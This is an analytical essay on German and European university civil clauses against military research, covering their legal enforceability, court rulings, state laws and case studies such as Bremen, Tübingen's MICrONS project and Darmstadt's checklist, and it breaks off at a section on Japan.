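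A civil clause stops a university from working for a defense company, but it doesn't stop a doctoral student from taking a job there after graduating and bringing knowledge that isn't in published papers. Some supporters want clauses to prevent universities from training specialists for military research. That would be hard for a university that teaches computer vision, because future radiologists' assistants and future weapons engineers take the same course.

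Premise 4 is therefore plausible for a general method released with its code, but much less plausible for work that only a few groups can do. "Powerless" is too strong a word for most charters because they can deny an army help and time, though an army with good suppliers probably loses very little.

The two cases can be combined without contradiction. Publication gives the results to every army, including hostile ones, while refusing to cooperate denies the home army help that hostile armies would still get from their own universities. A charter could then do nothing against the armies its supporters fear most and slightly hinder the one that defends them. Supporters can reply that a charter also covers foreign partners, as when CERN broke off contact with an institute that worked on ballistic missiles. Rieck himself worries that German-funded research could end up in Russian or Chinese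 weapons, and he would let universities check such partnerships one by one. So both sides accept that direct help matters, at least when the partner is an adversary.

### Rules for the users

If charters bind the wrong party, the obvious alternative is to bind armies. A rule on how armies use AI would apply to a drone whether its software came from a university, a company or the army's own laboratory, and scientists could go on publishing.

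States took a step towards such a rule in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, agreed to spend up to two years developing rules for lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be binding, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding.

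The talks can build on a list of elements that a group of government experts agreed on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said the list includes a description of the weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life, and measures on accountability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate accepted the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control the weapons.

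The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed stronger rules for a binding treaty. They would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, but not a civilian lorry that soldiers are using. Under these rules, an army could use the image-recognition group's method in an autonomous weapon that attacks tanks, but not in one that targets people.

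A treaty on autonomous weapons would be much more precise than a civil clause and would apply to armies themselves, but it would also be much narrower. An army could still use the method to search satellite images, plan supplies or suggest targets to a human officer. The treaty would do little to restrict most of these uses, so a researcher who objects to all military work would still want a charter.

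The treaty route has a problem similar to the first premise of the argument against charters. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a binding rule (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Some observers and former officers therefore want states to consider negotiating elsewhere. But a treaty written without the main arms producers would bind only the states that joined it, which would probably not include those with the most autonomous weapons.

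This also matters for the American argument, because "any lawful use" restrains an army only as far as the law does, and the US government has opposed binding international rules on these weapons. Anyone who wants governments rather than suppliers to limit military use should also ask governments to adopt limits.

A treaty and a charter can coexist. Someone who thinks charters are powerless has a good reason to put more effort into the Geneva talks, but those talks won't produce a rule on use before they end, which could be as late as 2028.

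### Letting each university decide

The Rectors' Conference (HRK) took a middle position in its resolution of 28 April 2026, recommending that each university decide for itself whether and how to contribute to security research. If such research conflicts with a civil clause, the HRK advises an open discussion across the whole university, "with the aim of reaffirming shared values" in a changed geopolitical situation. That wording allows a university to keep its clause, but the call for a new discussion suggests that some universities are expected to change their position.

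The HRK defines security research broadly, as any research that contributes to the security and resilience of society, including work on disinformation, disaster medicine and peace studies as well as weapons. It wants funding programmes with ordinary peer review, shared sites where researchers can choose to work under heightened security, and follow-on money for civilian projects that turn out to have a security use. The image-recognition group could then start with tumours on a civilian grant and apply for security funding once somebody noticed that its method could also recognise vehicles. A civil clause would have its clearest effect at that second stage, because the group could still publish the method but would have to decline the security grant.

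The rectors also concede to supporters of charters that they expect security research to affect publishing, and they ask how young researchers will build careers on work they can't fully publish. In 2024, an HRK spokesperson told Times Higher Education that changes in funding must not create "a kind of obligation" to do military research. The resolution formally keeps to this, but if most of the new money goes to security research, a university with a clause will give up more funding by keeping it.

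Letting each university decide is also less of a compromise than it sounds, because it conflicts with both the Bavarian ban on clauses and Rieck's preference for leaving the choice to researchers and their institutes. Johann-Dietrich Wörner, then president of the engineering academy acatech, wanted each university and research group to decide, with military research neither forced on universities nor forbidden. But if a university votes for a clause and one of its research groups wants a defence grant, the decision can't be left to both.

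According to Zivile Uni Kassel, most people at two well-attended internal discussions at the University of Kassel spoke in favour of its civilian-only clause. The senate then voted to change the clause, and students occupied the university in protest. Kirchner had warned in 2024 that dual-use research could cause severe conflicts among professors and students at German universities. In July, ntv had reported that other universities in Hesse were keeping their clauses (*Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest*, 2026).

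## Whether a charter is legally binding

A university in Hesse can keep its civil clause for as long as its senate wants, and the university that the clause restrains can also remove it. Kassel's clause stood in its basic statute, which works as a university's constitution. According to the statute's preface (Universität Kassel, 2024), the senate votes on the text after the university council gives its opinion, and the executive board has to agree.

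A charter is legally binding in a useful sense if someone can make the institution follow it and the institution can't easily repeal it. Most German clauses fail at least one of these conditions, and the strict ones also face the objection that they violate the constitution.

### Enforcing a charter and getting rid of it

A treaty is the hardest kind of charter to undo. CERN's convention can be amended only if every member state accepts the change in writing. Members can take disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice, and the council can end the membership of a state that fails in its essential obligations. But only states can use these remedies, so a physicist who thought that CERN had taken on military work would have to persuade a government to act.

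A state law overrides a university's own rules, so the university's senate can't repeal it, but a later majority in the state parliament can. State governments supervise whether universities follow the law, and they have been lenient. Bremen's government interpreted "peaceful" to include cooperation with a defensive army, and Thuringia's doesn't treat its law as a ban on research topics. Citizens who read the law more strictly can rarely challenge these interpretations in court, because German administrative courts normally hear cases only from people whose own rights are at stake.

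The university itself is responsible for enforcing a basic statute. On its web page *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, the staff campaign Zivile Universität Kassel asked the senate to set up an elected ethics commission that would decide independently of the senate and the executive board, and whose decisions would bind the university. The campaign presented this as a way to put the clause into practice, which suggests that the old clause had no such body to enforce it.

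A senate resolution is weaker still, and the University of Bremen's is the best documented case. Ralf Streibl, a psychologist at the university who helped draft the 2012 resolution, reports in *Bremer Universität bestätigt Zivilklausel* (2012) that the university's legal office called the clause a moral appeal that in principle carries no sanctions. The rector told the senate before the vote that a professor who violated it would face no disciplinary consequences. Streibl agrees, because a university can't suspend constitutional rights by resolution. State law also let university bodies decide only limited matters about research, such as its organisation, funding and areas of emphasis.

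If the leader of the image-recognition group at Bremen had signed a contract for targeting software in 2012, the professor would have kept both the job and the contract. But if a doctoral student had cited the clause and refused to work on the software, and the professor had threatened the student, the university's leadership would have had to protect the student. The university could also have denied the professor any research money beyond the guaranteed basic equipment. Streibl adds that parts of the university had for years raised the clause when hiring professors and talking to possible partners.

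This has a real legal effect for the student, which supports the argument that clauses protect people who refuse. It has little effect on the contract, because a professor whose project has generous funding from an arms company could probably do without the university's extra money.

The last level is a rule that a funder writes into the conditions of its grants. The funder can reject an application or reclaim money if the project breaks the conditions. This is the only level where a breach regularly has consequences, but the rule covers only the projects that the funder pays for, so the same group can do military work on another grant.

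| Level | Who can enforce it | Who can repeal it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (CERN) | Member states | All member states together | Dispute before an international court; a state can lose its membership |
| State law (Bremen, Thuringia) | The state government | The state parliament | Intervention by the state against the university |
| Basic statute (Kassel) | The university's own bodies | The senate, with the executive board's agreement | Whatever the university decides, within the limits of research freedom |
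| Senate resolution (Bremen, 2012) | The senate and the university's leadership | The senate | Moral pressure, loss of extra funds, protection for staff who refuse |
| Funder's rule (EU research programme) | The funder | The funder or its legislature | Rejection of the application or loss of the grant |

No row gives an outsider the power to stop a project, and none contains a sanction against an army that uses the results.

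### Denninger against Sachs

The German constitution, the Basic Law, gives the state no general power to restrict freedom of research. Horn, the critic who reads civil clauses as a use test, concludes that the state may limit research only by or under a formal law, and only where research conflicts with something else the constitution protects. The state must also weigh the two against each other in each case. Some medical research can be limited on these grounds because patients have constitutional rights too. Lawyers disagree about whether military research conflicts with anything comparable.

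The constitutional lawyer Michael Sachs thinks not. The University of Cologne's senate asked him for a statement on a proposed civil clause, which he published as Sachs (2013), in *Grenzen der Forschungsfreiheit und Aufnahme einer Zivilklausel in die Grundordnung*. His argument has five steps:

1. A civil clause, even in Cologne's cautious wording, would in practice infringe the research freedom of the university's scientists.
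2. Only a conflicting constitutional principle could justify that.
3. The Basic Law contains no principle against all activities connected with the military.
4. Even if it did, the infringement would generally need a law passed by parliament.
5. The higher education law of North Rhine-Westphalia, Cologne's state, listed what a university could add to its basic statute, and a civil clause wasn't on the list.

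Cologne's senate rejected the proposal.

Erhard Denninger, a law professor in Frankfurt, had come to the opposite conclusion in 2009. According to a Bundestag paper from that year, which plainly takes his side, he found that a civil clause was legally permissible and didn't violate research freedom, contrary to the view of the state government of Baden-Württemberg. He was writing for the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the trade unions, about the merger of the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, which had a peaceful-purposes rule, with the University of Karlsruhe, which had none.

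The two opinions answer different questions, though they are often cited as contradicting each other. The title that the Humanistische Union gives for Denninger's opinion refers to a clause in the law founding the new Karlsruhe institute, which a parliament would pass. Sachs was asked about a clause that a university would adopt for itself. His fourth and fifth steps are objections to Cologne's route and don't affect a clause like the one in Karlsruhe. A reader could accept Denninger's conclusion about state law and still agree with Sachs that a university senate can't impose a clause on professors.

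The third step is the crux. Supporters find the missing principle in the constitution's commitment to peace. Article 26 would support a ban on research for aggressive war, but it is much harder to find a constitutional basis for banning work with the Bundeswehr on reconnaissance or body armour.

Herzmann, who also reads the clauses as a use test, goes further than Sachs. He argues that neither the autonomy of universities nor the peace goal can justify a clause, whether the university or the state enacts it, so the only legal route is to amend the Basic Law. He suggests adding a sentence to Article 5 that allows a statute to restrict research in order to prevent military use of the results. He doubts that such a statute would be enough unless universities also had procedures for deciding case by case. Those procedures would be quite close to the ethics commission that Kassel's staff wanted,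 but Herzmann thinks they need a constitutional amendment first.

Bremen's supporters avoided the problem by settling for a weaker clause. Streibl argues that it is compatible with the constitution because it doesn't categorically forbid anybody to take part in research with a military use. This seems a good defence, but it leaves the clause with little force, and the same is likely to be true elsewhere. A charter that tells professors what they may not research invites Sachs's objection, while courts are unlikely to strike down one that only states an aim, because it hardly restricts anyone.

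Critics' legal argument hasn't always prevailed. Zivilklausel Uni Köln (2023), a campaign at the university that heard Sachs's statement, reports that Cologne's basic statute has contained a civil clause since 2016. By then, state law included a peace commitment, which may have removed some of the doubts about the fifth step.

### What the Bavarian court decided

The most important recent decision comes from Bavaria, whose law of 23 July 2024 did four things:

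- Universities "should" cooperate with the Bundeswehr.
- They must do so if the science ministry, on the Bundeswehr's application, finds that national security requires it.
- Research results may also serve the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies.
- Universities may not restrict research to civilian uses by a civil clause.

A trade union and more than 200 other applicants challenged the law through a *Popularklage*, a procedure that lets anybody ask the state's constitutional court to review a Bavarian law. The court's *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) upheld one of the four provisions, struck down another and didn't rule on the merits of the other two.

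The court declared void the provision obliging universities to cooperate when a ministry's finding required it, mainly because Bavaria had no power to enact it. Only the federal parliament may legislate on defence, and the provision was clearly about defence because the Bundeswehr had to apply and national security was the criterion. The court found this breach of the division of powers obvious and serious, so the provision also violated research freedom. The court did not hold that a duty to work with the army is unlawful in itself, so the judgment leaves open whether the federal parliament could impose one. It upheld the general rule that universities "should" cooperate because that rule names no specific defence purpose.

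The court ruled that the challenges to the ban on civil clauses and to the rule on military use of results were inadmissible, because the applicants had not shown how either provision could violate a basic right in the Bavarian constitution. The court considered three rights.

The court first looked at the freedom of individual researchers and held that the ban on civil clauses helps them, since it removes a limit their university might set. Anyone who wants to do only civilian research can still do so. The court then turned to the universities' own research freedom, which they can invoke against the state. It held that a civil clause doesn't protect anyone's independence, because it excludes certain kinds of research. A university therefore can't rely on research freedom to impose a clause on its own researchers.

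The third was the universities' right to govern themselves, and on this the applicants came closest to succeeding. The court accepted that the ban affects universities' power to write their own statutes, because it stops them from limiting their research to non-military topics. But any resulting claim would belong to a university, and no university or faculty was among the applicants. The court didn't decide whether the ban goes too far.

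Commentators have often reported that the court decided more than it did. AStA Universität Paderborn told students in its guide that the court had allowed states to ban civil clauses, and junge Welt reported much the same. In practice the ban does stand, and the court's reasoning on research freedom would make it hard to challenge on that ground. A Bavarian university could still bring a case on grounds of self-government, but it would probably have to want a civil clause badly enough to sue its own state. That isn't very likely among universities that Blume describes as eager to work with the Bundeswehr.

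The Bavarian court said that research freedom doesn't protect a university's decision to adopt a civil clause. It didn't find such clauses unconstitutional, and it didn't have to say whether a university in a state without a ban may adopt one. The minutes of Universität Potsdam (2026) record that "rulings exist" according to which clauses in university rules violate research freedom, without naming any. If the senate was thinking of the Bavarian decision, published a few weeks earlier, it misread the ruling.

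The judgment does support Sachs's third step a little. According to the court's summary, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the judgment cites the Federal Constitutional Court's view that the Bundeswehr's ability to function has constitutional rank. The Bavarian court used this point to defend visits by army officers to schools, but it would also count against reading the Basic Law as hostile to military research in general.

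### Who may put the results to military use

The provision on research results looked alarming because it said that results may serve military purposes without specifying who may use them that way. It could have meant that the army may use a university's inventions without its permission.

The court rejected that reading. It held that the provision only prevents a civil clause from stopping a holder of the inventor's rights who wants to allow military use. The ban on civil clauses is the next sentence of the law, so the court read the two together. It also noted that, according to the explanation accompanying the bill, the law left private patent rights and the individual researcher's freedom untouched. Finally, it reasoned that Bavaria couldn't have weakened patent protection anyway, because only the federal parliament legislates on it.

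If the image-recognition group in Munich patents its method, its university can't use a clause to stop the inventor from licensing it to a drone maker. The Bundeswehr also can't use this provision to demand the patent or the unpublished code. German universities can claim their employees' inventions, and would then hold the rights themselves. A university that did so could presumably still refuse a particular licensee, as any owner can, as long as it didn't adopt a general rule against military use.

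In its submissions, the Bavarian government called the provision a "ban on a ban" and argued that it forbids only a total exclusion of military research or use. It said universities could still name non-military research as a focus in their statutes. On this reading, a sentence like Tübingen's, which says that research should serve peaceful purposes, might be legal in Bavaria, but the CERN sentence would not be. The court didn't adopt the government's reading, so a university that relied on it would be taking some risk.

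### State laws that came and went

Bavaria is the only state discussed here that forbids civil clauses. In April 2024, Rieck listed five states that had, or used to have, a civil clause in their higher education law.

| State | Clause in state law | Position since |
|---|---|---|
| Lower Saxony | 1993–2002 | Repealed |
| Thuringia | Since 2006, with a further date of 2018 | On the books in April 2024; it asks universities to adopt a clause |
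| North Rhine-Westphalia | 2014–2019 | Repealed; since July 2026 universities may adopt a peace aim |
| Bremen | Since 2015 | In force, but opposition parties and the science senator want to abolish it |
| Saxony-Anhalt | Since 2021 | On the books in April 2024 according to Rieck, though acatech's 2022 count leaves it out |

The disagreement about Saxony-Anhalt appears in *Militarisierung der Forschung*, a working paper from the trade union Ver.di. It quotes the presidents of the engineering academy acatech, who wrote in 2022 that only Bremen and Thuringia had a civil clause in state law. They described such a clause as limiting universities to research for civilian purposes. They may have left out Saxony-Anhalt because they didn't count looser commitments to peace. By that strict definition, Thuringia is a doubtful case too, given how its government reads the law.

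These laws haven't lasted long. Lower Saxony's lasted nine years and North Rhine-Westphalia's five. Bremen's has reached eleven but may not last much longer. In Hesse, which has clauses at universities but isn't on Rieck's list, the coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed to review them. A researcher who chooses a university because of a state clause has good reason to expect the rule to change during their career.

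North Rhine-Westphalia's legislature has brought back the language of a repealed clause without its effect. The 2014 clause dealt with universities' contribution to a peaceful, democratic and sustainable world, and its repeal took effect on 1 October 2019. The *Gesetz betreffend die Stärkung der Hochschullandschaft* of 21 July 2026 inserted a new section 3(7), under which universities "may" provide in their basic statutes that they pursue the aim of a peaceful, democratic and sustainable society that is also "secure within and without" (*nach innen und außen sicher*).

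The word "may" leaves the choice to each university, so the state can't enforce the aim against a university that ignores it. The new words about security matter at least as much, because a university that adopts the aim in full commits itself to external security, which armies exist to provide. If the image-recognition group tuned its method to find tanks for the Bundeswehr, its leader could cite the peace clause in support of the project.

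The provision is also relevant to Sachs's fifth step. If state law still gives an exhaustive list of what a basic statute may contain, it now expressly permits a peace aim but not a ban on military research. That would make a strict clause harder to defend than before. If the list isn't exhaustive, section 3(7) adds little, because universities could already include such an aim in their statutes.

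### Paderborn's vote

When the state clause disappeared in 2019, the student parliament at Paderborn, in the same state, voted 20 to 0, with three abstentions, to demand a clause in the university's own statute. The university later had such a clause, which allowed only civilian and peaceful work.

On 8 July 2026 the senate changed the clause. The account of the vote comes from the losing side, in the Studierendenparlament der Universität Paderborn's *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel* (2026), which the student parliament adopted two weeks later. The students call the change a de facto abolition of the clause. The executive board proposed it, and the students say that neither of the two senate meetings contained a real debate. The wording that passed reached the senate shortly before the vote, supposedly with the agreement of all academic staff below professor level, but the students say it came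 from a collection of suggestions by staff representatives in a single faculty. The final text may therefore differ from the sentence about a "peaceful and democratic society" announced beforehand in the student guide.

The main reason given for the change was that civil clauses are unconstitutional. The student parliament says this rested on the assessment of an employment lawyer who works for the university, and that nobody obtained an opinion from a constitutional lawyer. Sachs and Herzmann both hold a version of the view that the clauses are unconstitutional, but it is disputed, and the Bavarian court had not confirmed it four months before the change.

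The students suspect that the legal reason was a pretext, but their statement offers no proof. The senate could have had other motives. Before the vote, AStA Universität Paderborn's guide had warned that a university with a strict clause might be shut out of future government programmes for dual-use research, and that the old clause conflicted with the aims of the coming state law. A senate that wanted the money didn't need a constitutional argument, because it can amend its own statute with or without a reason, so the legal argument mainly helps to make the change look legally required.

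Legal doubt can therefore weaken a clause even if no court strikes it down. If a university's lawyers merely say that the clause might be unlawful, its supporters have to answer them. Supporters could reduce the doubt with a legal opinion like Denninger's, but his concerned a state law, and North Rhine-Westphalia no longer has a state law that would help them.

### Opening a rule without breaking it

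Repeal is at least visible. An institution can also leave a clause in place and reduce what it covers.

In Karlsruhe, a merger left a civilian-only clause in force for only part of the new institution. Since 1956, the nuclear research centre's statute had contained the sentence "The company pursues only peaceful purposes". The plan to combine the centre with the university drew an international appeal from 60 public figures, including the mayor of Hiroshima and the Nobel-winning physicist Jack Steinberger, because it would bring nuclear research and arms research under one roof. Denninger's opinion showed that the state could prevent this by putting a clause into the founding law. According to the list of clauses by Hochschulen für den Frieden, as of 2018 the old rule still applied, but only to the nuclear research part of the new Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Computer scientists in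 the rest of the institute were free to work for arms companies.

Redefining a charter's terms can also weaken it, as Bremen's state government showed with the word "peaceful". Kassel's senate changed the wording itself, but the result still sounds like a commitment. According to Hog, the draft encourages members of the university "to contribute to the peaceful coexistence of people". Signing a contract with the Bundeswehr would not breach that wording, so the question of sanctions does not arise.

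Funders can also change their rules, and this may matter more to AI researchers than any senate vote. The regulation that set up Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires the programme's research to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Funding therefore depends on the purpose of the research, and this condition applies to universities across Europe, including those that never adopted a civilian clause.

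The European Commission's January 2024 white paper on dual-use research included the option of dropping the exclusive civilian focus in parts of the next research programme. In 2025 the Commission proposed letting the current programme's start-up fund support dual-use companies as well. If EU legislators change the civilian-only condition, no university would be breaking a promise. But clauses that rely on the funder test would be harder to apply, because an EU research grant would no longer be a reliable sign of civilian work, and university committees would have to check the conditions of each call.

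## Whether institutions with a charter do less military work

Hardly anyone outside a university can enforce its civil clause, so evidence that a clause works has to come from what the university does. The best evidence would be a comparison of military contracts at similar universities with and without a clause. Comparing one university before and after it adopted a clause would also help, if it did military work beforehand. A record of refused projects would show whether anybody applied the rule, but not how much work the clause deterred.

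Comparing universities that have a civilian-only clause with those that don't can mislead, because a university that votes for a clause probably has fewer staff who wanted to work with the military in the first place. Comparing a university before and after it adopts a clause can also mislead, because clauses tend to coincide with a student campaign or a press scandal, either of which could discourage researchers from taking military money even without a rule.

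Nobody seems to have published a study that deals with these problems. The German evidence consists of a list of universities that took defence money, a search through old contracts in Bremen, a dispute over an AI project in Tübingen and a review procedure in Darmstadt. Japan has much better figures, because its defence ministry has counted applications to its research fund by type of institution since 2015.

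### Defence ministry money with and without a clause

In 2013 the Greens in the German parliament asked which universities received third-party funds from the defence ministry, and the government named 26. IMI (2013) pointed out that four of them, Tübingen, Rostock, Göttingen and Konstanz, had civil clauses.

IMI's map of clauses from that year lists only a selection of 14 institutions. Four of them took defence money, compared with 22 of roughly 400 others. Institutions on the map were therefore about five times as likely to take defence money, but the clauses almost certainly did not cause the difference. They were mostly at large research universities, while the 400 include many small colleges that do little research. A fair comparison would match universities by size and subject, and the list is too short for that.

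The four cases also involve different kinds of funding. Göttingen and Konstanz received their funding from a budget line for soldiers' medical care, food, clothing and housing. Konstanz's 1991 resolution rejects research for armaments, above all weapons of mass destruction, so a study of uniforms or barracks wouldn't breach it. Göttingen's senate adopted its clause in February 2013, and the ministry may have agreed to the funding before then.

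Rostock's funding is harder to explain than Tübingen's. The two universities have almost identical clauses, Rostock's dating from 2011, but Rostock's money came from the budget line for defence technology, while Tübingen was due to receive €66,000 for military medicine. The federal budget reserved the military medicine line for research of "predominantly military interest", and IMI asked how Tübingen could reconcile this with its clause. Tübingen could answer that treating the wounded is a peaceful purpose whoever pays for it, just as the image-recognition group could defend a defence ministry grant for finding tumours.

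The list therefore shows that clauses don't keep defence money out, but not whether they reduce it. Göttingen's clause could in principle produce better evidence, because it calls on the university's leadership to make sure that researchers report projects with a recognisably military purpose, and to inform the senate about them once a year.

Alongside its 1991 commitment, the University of Dortmund has a model research contract in which the client promises to use the results only for civilian purposes. An arms company would have to get that clause removed or take its contract elsewhere, so the clause could keep out military work without anybody having to refuse it. Work kept out this way would not appear in a record of refusals.

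### Bremen searches its own contracts

Later in 2013, the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcaster NDR reported that at least 22 universities and research institutes had confirmed accepting more than €10 million from the Pentagon since 2000, according to Cleaver's *German universities use Pentagon research cash*. Some accounts mention 18 universities instead, which is consistent with the first figure if the other four were research institutes. The Greens in Bremen, however, referred to 22 universities "and further" research institutions.

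The amount works out at roughly €800,000 a year for all 22 institutions together, a tiny fraction of German universities' third-party funds. But it includes only what institutions confirmed, and some of the work was plainly military. Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich received more than €470,000 to improve military explosives, and Marburg worked on navigation for drones and guided munitions. The US Army Research Laboratory paid Saarland University more than €130,000 for mathematical research on the structure of language, which the university called pure research with many possible uses.

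Bremen was the embarrassing case because of its civilian-only clause. The Greens in the state parliament asked the state government, called the Senate, for an explanation, and it replied in *Pentagon-Projekt* (Bremer Senat, 2014).

The project used an instrument on a European environmental satellite to measure metal and meteorite dust in the atmosphere, 70 to 140 kilometres up. The US Air Force department paid $40,000 in 2011 and the defence department paid the same in 2012, enough for one doctoral position. The researchers published their results in ordinary journals. The project would easily pass the purpose test but fail the funder test.

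Nobody applied either test at the time. The university's governing bodies didn't know about the project, and the university thought basic research didn't need to be checked under the clause. Its new procedure for doubtful projects took effect on 21 August 2012, after the project had been approved. The state government replied that under existing law the university had to judge whether a project complied with the clause, and that the government knew of nothing to suggest a breach.

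The Greens also asked about the university's 2012 review, which was supposed to cover ten years of third-party funding. The university had run 4,370 projects between 2003 and 2011. It couldn't check them all because there were too many and it had no complete database of third-party funding. So it searched only research and development contracts worth more than €20,000, and found 11 that were relevant to the clause, worth about €1.858 million in total over nine years.

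| Client | Flagged contracts | Value (€) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | 2 | 388,903 | Automatic diagnosis for system tests; wireless control of cargo loading |
| Astrium | 5 | 547,135 | Sensors to detect microbes on the International Space Station |
| EADS Space Transportation | 2 | 813,846 | Technology for the upper stage of the Ariane 5 rocket |
| OHB | 1 | 87,399 | An office for environmental and security monitoring |
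| Rheinmetall | 1 | 20,400 | A study on detecting people who are shooting |

The university seems to have looked mainly at who the client was. Ten of the 11 contracts were with aerospace companies, and several of those, such as the one for microbe sensors, had no obvious military purpose. The Rheinmetall study, the most military of the 11, exceeded the €20,000 threshold by only €400. If arms companies often buy small studies like this one, the search would have missed most of them.

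The university's search for projects that might conflict with the clause also missed the atmospheric project, which caused a scandal a year later. The 2011 payment of about €29,420 was above the threshold and within the period searched. The university may have classed the project as a grant and searched only contracts, or it may have seen no reason to flag basic research.

The government didn't mention any contract that the university had refused. This is weak evidence against the clause, since the university may have turned companies away long before a contract existed, and Streibl reports that parts of the university did raise the clause with possible partners. But it does suggest that for 26 years nobody kept the records needed to find out. Researchers signed quite a few of the 11 contracts even though a strict reading of the 1986 resolution would have excluded them.

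### Tübingen and the mouse brain

The most important case for AI is in Tübingen. From 2015, researchers there took part in MICrONS, a programme combining neuroscience and machine learning. The money came from IARPA, which does for the American intelligence services roughly what DARPA does for the armed forces. The fullest account is *Cyber Valley, MPG und US-Geheimdienste* by Marischka (2020), a critic who writes for IMI.

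The scientific problem was that machines needed far more examples than people to learn what something looks like. David Cox, a Harvard researcher in the programme, said that an AI had to see thousands of dogs and thousands of things that weren't dogs, while his daughter had needed only one dog. MICrONS aimed to find out how brains manage this and to copy the method:

1. Researchers recorded activity in a piece of a mouse's visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. The piece was only about a millimetre across but contained around 100,000 nerve cells and a billion connections.
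2. Depending on the team, they used fluorescent proteins, labelled individual cells with modified viruses, or cut the brain into extremely thin slices and mapped them.
3. From these data they tried to work out the rules by which the tissue processes images.
4. They then built those rules into artificial neural networks and tested them on "scene parsing", which means breaking a complicated scene down into separate objects and events.

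IARPA chose this task because it had many applications in intelligence work and was the "simplest hard task" on which to judge whether the approach had succeeded. The agency also wanted methods that would work on any kind of data, not just images. At a meeting for applicants in July 2014, it described the programme as applied research for the intelligence community. The programme's manager, Jacob Vogelstein, expected it to transform that community.

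When the funding became a public issue in Tübingen, the university said it had checked the project before the funding began and found nothing objectionable, and that the results were of no direct use to intelligence services or the military. Fabian Sinz, who led one of the groups, called the work "free basic research" and noted that Tübingen was only one partner. Baylor College of Medicine in Houston had won the contract and passed part of it on. The university's spokesman went further, saying that nothing in the project was secret and that an intelligence service could use none of it.

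The narrower claim is plausible, because a map of mouse neurons won't help an analyst pick out a missile launcher in a satellite image. The spokesman's claim is much harder to believe. IARPA funded research into better ways to recognise objects in complicated scenes, and chose that task partly because its customers needed it. If the research had gone as well as IARPA hoped, intelligence services would have been among the first to use it.

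The university's clause doesn't forbid this. Under the clause, research "should serve peaceful purposes", and the researchers' purpose was to understand vision. The university could consider its own staff's aims and ignore the funder's. Marischka also writes that opponents of Cyber Valley, the AI research cluster that Sinz's group belonged to, rarely accused it of weapons research. They objected that the region was concentrating on a technology with obvious military value, in partnership with companies that also supply armed forces.

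The publication terms are more worrying. By default, IARPA encouraged researchers to publish but required them to send it their papers first, and it could object to them. Partners could negotiate different terms, and it is unclear what Tübingen's part of the contract contained. The default terms would fail the publication check that Brosius and colleagues propose.

Members of the Left party in the Bundestag asked whether money from IARPA conflicted with the clause. The federal government avoided the question in its June 2020 reply, *Engagement ausländischer Geheimdienste beim Cyber Valley bei Tübingen*. It wrote that universities were responsible for adopting and following such rules themselves, under the supervision of the states. It accepted that a foreign intelligence service's involvement in a university project carries an abstract risk of leaks, sabotage or influence on the findings.

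In its answers to common questions about Cyber Valley, Tübingen says that the universities involved do no armaments research, and gives the clause as one reason why they can't. This misuses the clause, because having one isn't evidence that researchers follow it, especially when the university that adopted it also decides what "peaceful" means.

### Darmstadt's eight questions

Darmstadt has a more demanding procedure, at least on paper. Its *Completing the Zivilklausel checklist*, a guide for researchers written after a senate meeting in November 2014, explains eight questions that they should answer while planning a project. In shortened form:

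1. Is this purely basic research? If so, go straight to question 5.
2. Does it have peaceful objectives?
3. Does it serve only civilian purposes, including police work?
4. If military use is possible, is it for anything other than protection, supply, reconnaissance or immediate defence?
5. Will later optimisation favour peaceful uses?
6. Is the client a military body or an arms business?
7. Could the university become so dependent on the money that it can't refuse the client's wishes?
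8. Could military secrecy delay or prevent publication?

A researcher whose answers raise doubts can drop the project, add a written justification to the file that goes to the administration, or send the proposal to the university's Ethics Commission, which then advises or votes on it. The commission's main task under TU Darmstadt's *Satzung der Technischen Universität Darmstadt für die Bildung einer Ethikkommission* (2015) is to assess research on people, human samples and personal data. Reviewing this kind of project is a secondary task.

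The questions are quite good at separating cases that a simple ban would treat alike. The guide names pattern recognition as a dual-use field, so the image-recognition group couldn't just declare its work civilian. It would have to consider what it was optimising for. Darmstadt's engineers can sometimes settle that question through design, as in the guide's example of a lightweight rescue robot that nobody can fit with armour. Software gives the group fewer such options, because anyone with the code can retrain it on different images.

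The guide's hardest AI example is algorithms that help combat drones tell combatants from civilians. Under question 2, the guide lists them as an example of problematic research, but under question 4 it counts distinguishing combatants and preventing civilian deaths as "protection", an acceptable military purpose. The difference may be whether the software guides a weapon or helps a peacekeeper avoid a mistake, but the same trained model could do both.

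The funder's identity also matters more than the university's clause suggests. According to the guide, a military client isn't in itself a reason for exclusion, but pure research such as number theory would have a military purpose if a defence ministry paid for it. On that reasoning, the tumour grant looks doubtful too. MICrONS would count as basic research and go straight to question 5, and its result on question 6 would depend on whether the researcher named the client as the medical college in Houston or the intelligence agency behind it.

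Researchers at TU Darmstadt first judge their own projects. The guide describes the checklist as a way to uncover possible problems rather than to find grounds for exclusion, and a researcher who sees no problem has no reason to contact the commission. The commission works confidentially and reports to the senate once a year, only in aggregated form. The university doesn't seem to publish how many proposals the commission has examined under the clause or how many it has rejected.

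A before-and-after comparison wouldn't reveal much either. In a paper explaining why it was considering a clause, TU Darmstadt noted that no current research project had prompted the discussion. If the university was doing little military work at the time, the clause had little to reduce. It might instead affect people who join later. TU Darmstadt's (2022) rules on good research practice make respecting the clause part of a researcher's professional responsibility, and new employees confirm that they have received the rules when they are hired.

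### Japan before and after 2017

Japan comes closest to a natural experiment, because the defence ministry's figures begin two years before the Science Council's 2017 statement against the fund.

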